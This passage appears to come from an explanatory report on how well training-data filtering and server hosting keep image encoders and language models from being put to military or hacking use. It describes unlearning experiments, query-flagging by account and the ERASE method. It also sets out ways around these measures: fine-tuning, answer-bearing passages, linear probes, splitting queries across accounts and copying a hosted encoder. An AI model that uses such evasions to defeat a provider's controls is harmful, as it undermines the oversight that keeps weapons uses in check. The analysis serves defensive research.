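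O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot, since anyone who can run 100 can easily run a few thousand more. They expect the shortage of good training data to be the larger obstacle, and note that the biology documents and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce. Pictures of tanks are much easier to find, and van Woerden and colleagues gathered theirs from public sources.

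Filtering also failed to stop the models from answering well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. No defence in the study withstood such passages combined with fine-tuning. Probing a vision encoder is similar in that the attacker's labelled pictures supply the categories that the encoder never learned.

### A smaller effect on hacking

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, filtered the training data of a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters and open weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed this material from both the training text and the environments in which the model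 was trained by trial and error.

On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on unfiltered data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%, so the filter prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

One likely reason is that finding flaws in software takes many of the same skills as writing it, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at programming. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, and filtering the later training data could not remove what K3 had already learned.

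O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of the training documents. It seems to work less well on general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. Recognising a tank is probably more like hacking than virology, because a model can learn much of what it needs from harmless examples.

### Removing classes from image data

No published experiment seems to have removed military vehicles from the training data of a large vision encoder and then probed the encoder for them. The closest evidence comes from machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget part of its data. Researchers in that field compare their methods with a network retrained from scratch without the data, which is what a perfect filter would produce.

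In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) removed whole classes from three standard sets of small photographs and retrained networks on the remaining classes. The retrained networks never predicted a removed class. The table shows how well two new heads, using these networks' features, recognised pictures of the removed classes. One is the usual linear head, and the other assigns each picture to the class whose average features are nearest.

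| Classes removed | Original network, linear head | Retrained network, linear head | Retrained network, nearest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 94.0% | 77.4% | 47.1% |
| 3 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 94.0% | 67.3% | 37.1% |
| 1 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 75.0% | 85.2% | 70.4% |
| 10 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 75.9% | 60.9% | 43.2% |
| 1 of 200 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 60.8% | 46.4% | 71.2% |
| 20 of 200 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 66.1% | 30.4% | 44.3% |

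The networks could still separate most pictures of classes they had never seen, but removing more classes lowered accuracy more. The largest drop was on Tiny-ImageNet, from 66.1% to 30.4%. The nearest-average head reached 44.3% there, so the linear head had not used all the information in the features. The rise on CIFAR-100, where only one class was removed, may be due to chance, because that class has only 100 test pictures.

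The result also depends on which class is removed and on the probe. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a linear head recognised 45.1% of aeroplanes using a network retrained on CIFAR-10 without them, compared with 98.2% using the original network. CIFAR-10 has no other aircraft class, whereas a network retrained without trucks can still learn from cars. But the head was trained for only ten epochs, which may have been too few.

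Most of the features a probe uses to recognise a removed class come from training on other classes. In *Forgotten but Recognizable*, Cai, Kim and Joo (2026) retrained a network without some CIFAR-100 classes and found that a new linear head recognised 75.5% of pictures from those classes, compared with 4.6% when the network had random weights. Across their experiments, networks that were more accurate on the classes they had trained on also let a new head recognise the missing classes better. If that holds for large encoders, filtering would be least effective for the strongest ones.

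Removing classes had a larger effect when the program also had to locate objects. With five classes missing from PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday scenes, the score for outlining objects of those classes fell from 67.6 to 42.3, and the score for drawing boxes around them fell from 63.4 to 40.1. A detector learns to treat anything outside its list of classes as background, which may be why its scores fell more than a classifier's.

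All these networks learned from labels, which encourages them to ignore differences that don't affect the label. Self-supervised encoders such as DINOv3 train without labels, so they may keep more of what separates unfamiliar objects. In an older experiment that supports this, Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021, *PASS*) used automatic detectors to remove pictures of people from ImageNet and trained a self-supervised network on the rest. After fine-tuning, it scored 64.8 at mapping the surface of people's bodies and 55.4 at detecting people, compared with 65.0 and 55.5 for a network trained with people included. A network trained on PASS, a separate dataset that human annotators had also checked for people, did equally well.

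The fine-tuning set contained tens of thousands of pictures of people, so the network could learn what the filter had removed. Someone with a few hundred pictures of tanks would depend more on the encoder. Still, the encoder didn't need pictures of humans or their body parts in its pre-training data to be a good starting point.

### How trucks can teach an encoder about tanks

A head can recognise tanks without a dedicated tank feature, as long as some combination of features differs between tanks and the other vehicles in its training set. Suppose an encoder has learned three features from civilian pictures: caterpillar tracks from excavators, large wheels from lorries, and long tubes from pipes and cranes. A tank scores high on tracks and tubes, a towed howitzer on wheels and tubes, and a wheeled troop carrier on wheels alone. A linear head can separate all three, although none of them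 appeared in the encoder's training data.

This reasoning is weaker for types that look alike. Telling one model of tank from another may depend on the shape of a turret or the spacing of the road wheels, and an encoder trained on civilian pictures is less likely to learn such details. Filtering might therefore hinder a program that identifies the exact type more than one that only distinguishes tanks from howitzers.

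Filtering should also have a larger effect when the restricted images look unlike the rest of the data, as the radar images in Inkawhich's tests did. Ordinary photographs of tanks are not as distinct.

A provider could also remove the related civilian classes. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2022) suggests this would work. It measured how much each ImageNet class helped a new task when the encoder stayed unchanged, and found that removing the most helpful classes reduced performance on that task far more than removing random ones. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025), Kim, Cha and Kim argue that removing random classes is too easy a test of forgetting, because similar classes preserve much of the same knowledge, and propose removing the classes closest to the later task. For tanks, those would probably include tractors, excavators and lorries, which a general encoder is supposed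 to recognise.

### What a filter misses

Web images often lack reliable captions, so a provider who wants to remove even a narrow category, such as tanks, from the training data needs another model to recognise them. Filtering would have added little work for DINOv3, because Siméoni and colleagues had already used an older encoder to group their images by similarity and could have dropped the groups showing armoured vehicles.

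Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested more than 20 ways of finding pictures of children so that developers could leave them out of an image generator's training data. The best method found 94% of them. If one in 100,000 of DINOv3's 1.7 billion training images showed a military vehicle, a filter that caught 94% of those 17,000 images would leave about 1,000. An encoder might learn little from so few, but van Woerden and colleagues trained their classifiers with only 288 pictures.

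Creţu and colleagues concluded that filtering an image generator's training data gave limited protection when the generator stayed on a server and none when its weights were open, because fine-tuning could reintroduce the missing subject even after perfect filtering. Filtering also made the generator worse at harmless related subjects, such as playgrounds. There is little reason to expect filtering to work better for encoders, because telling pictures apart is easier than drawing them.

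Filtering is also hard to revise. A provider who forgot to exclude drones, or who later wants to serve a war museum, would have to retrain the encoder. But filtering, unlike SpecDef or EncoderLock, makes no hidden change to the weights that an attacker could find and reverse.

### What a server can check

A provider that keeps the encoder on a server can still close an account, correct a mistake or withdraw the encoder after release, whereas nobody can recall open weights. Users cannot fine-tune the encoder unless the provider offers fine-tuning as a service.

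The provider sees every picture a customer sends, along with the account, its payment details and the number and timing of its queries. It can use a classifier to flag pictures of military vehicles, but judging each picture on its own would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one picture in 10,000 shows a military vehicle, and the classifier catches 94% of these but also flags 1% of the others. Among a million pictures, it would flag 94 correctly and about 10,000 wrongly.

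Counting flags per account works much better. An account that submitted the 288 training pictures from the TNO experiment would collect about 271 flags, while an ordinary account that submitted the same number of pictures would collect about three. The provider would also have to verify its customers' identities, because a customer could otherwise keep each count low by spreading pictures across many accounts.

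Limits on how many images a user can submit would not stop anyone from getting features for so few training pictures. They matter more once the classifier is in use, because it still needs the server to encode each new image. A hosted encoder is therefore a poor choice for a drone whose radio link the enemy is jamming, though an analyst sorting photographs in an office would not have this problem.

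As Cai and colleagues point out, the customer trains the classifier on its own computers with labels it already holds. The provider therefore does not see the labels, the classifier or its purpose. A news archive, a maker of model kits and an army could all submit the same pictures of tanks. To tell them apart, the provider has to ask what they are doing and decide whether to believe them. Customers can also copy a hosted encoder, at least approximately, by training their own network to imitate its outputs.

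Hosting restricts military use only if the provider wants it to. Clarifai, for example, worked on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage. There seems to be no public account of a provider enforcing a ban on military use of image features, so it is unclear how well such checks work.

### Changing the features before they leave

A provider that detects a restricted picture can refuse to process it. It could also serve a locked encoder, such as one protected by EncoderLock, or alter the features of that picture alone. Cai and colleagues developed a method of the last kind, called ERASE. When the service's own classifier assigns a picture to a restricted class, ERASE picks a permitted class at random and moves the features to where pictures of that class normally lie. For a single feature, the rule is

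new value = m₂ + (s₂ / s₁) · (old value − m₁),

where m₁ and s₁ are the average and the spread of the restricted class, and m₂ and s₂ are those of the permitted one. If tanks average 10 with a spread of 2, and buses average 3 with a spread of 1, a tank with a value of 12 gets 3 + ½ · 2 = 4, which is an ordinary value for a bus. With many features, a matrix replaces the ratio of the spreads. The service remembers its choice for each picture, so that a customer who sends the same one twice gets the same answer.

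In a test on CIFAR-100 with five restricted classes, a new linear head recognised none of the restricted pictures and still classified 78.4% of the others correctly. But the basic version only estimates where the permitted classes lie, which leaves traces that help distinguish restricted pictures from permitted ones. Linear detectors barely picked up these traces. With 20 restricted classes, however, another detector shown one picture of each kind could tell which was restricted about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An army that only wanted to know whether a vehicle was military could use that signal. A second version, which stores the average and spread of every class in advance, reduced that detector's success rate to 50.4%.

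ERASE can only move the features of pictures that the service's classifier recognises as restricted, and the tests used classes that the classifier had been trained on. It would also give the war museum wrong features without explanation, unless the provider exempted approved customers. The method is useless if the encoder's weights are open, because a user can run the encoder and skip the last step.

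### What users give up

Customers of a hosted encoder have to send their images to another company, which a hospital or factory may be unable to do. To catch a weapons developer by screening queries, the provider has to inspect every customer's images. Customers also need a network connection and have to pay for as long as they use the encoder. If the provider replaces the encoder with a newer one, the features change and every customer has to retrain the head it built on them.

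Without the ability to fine-tune, a civilian customer with unusual pictures can also lose several points of accuracy, as the TNO team would have.

Researchers lose the most when the encoder stays on a server. They can still run a probe on the features they receive, but they cannot study the encoder's layers, look for hidden flaws or repeat an experiment after the provider has changed the model. O'Brien and colleagues, who list transparency and independent research among the benefits of open weights, released their filtered models so that others could test them. Rosati and colleagues were then able to find how much sooner the protection failed at a higher learning rate.
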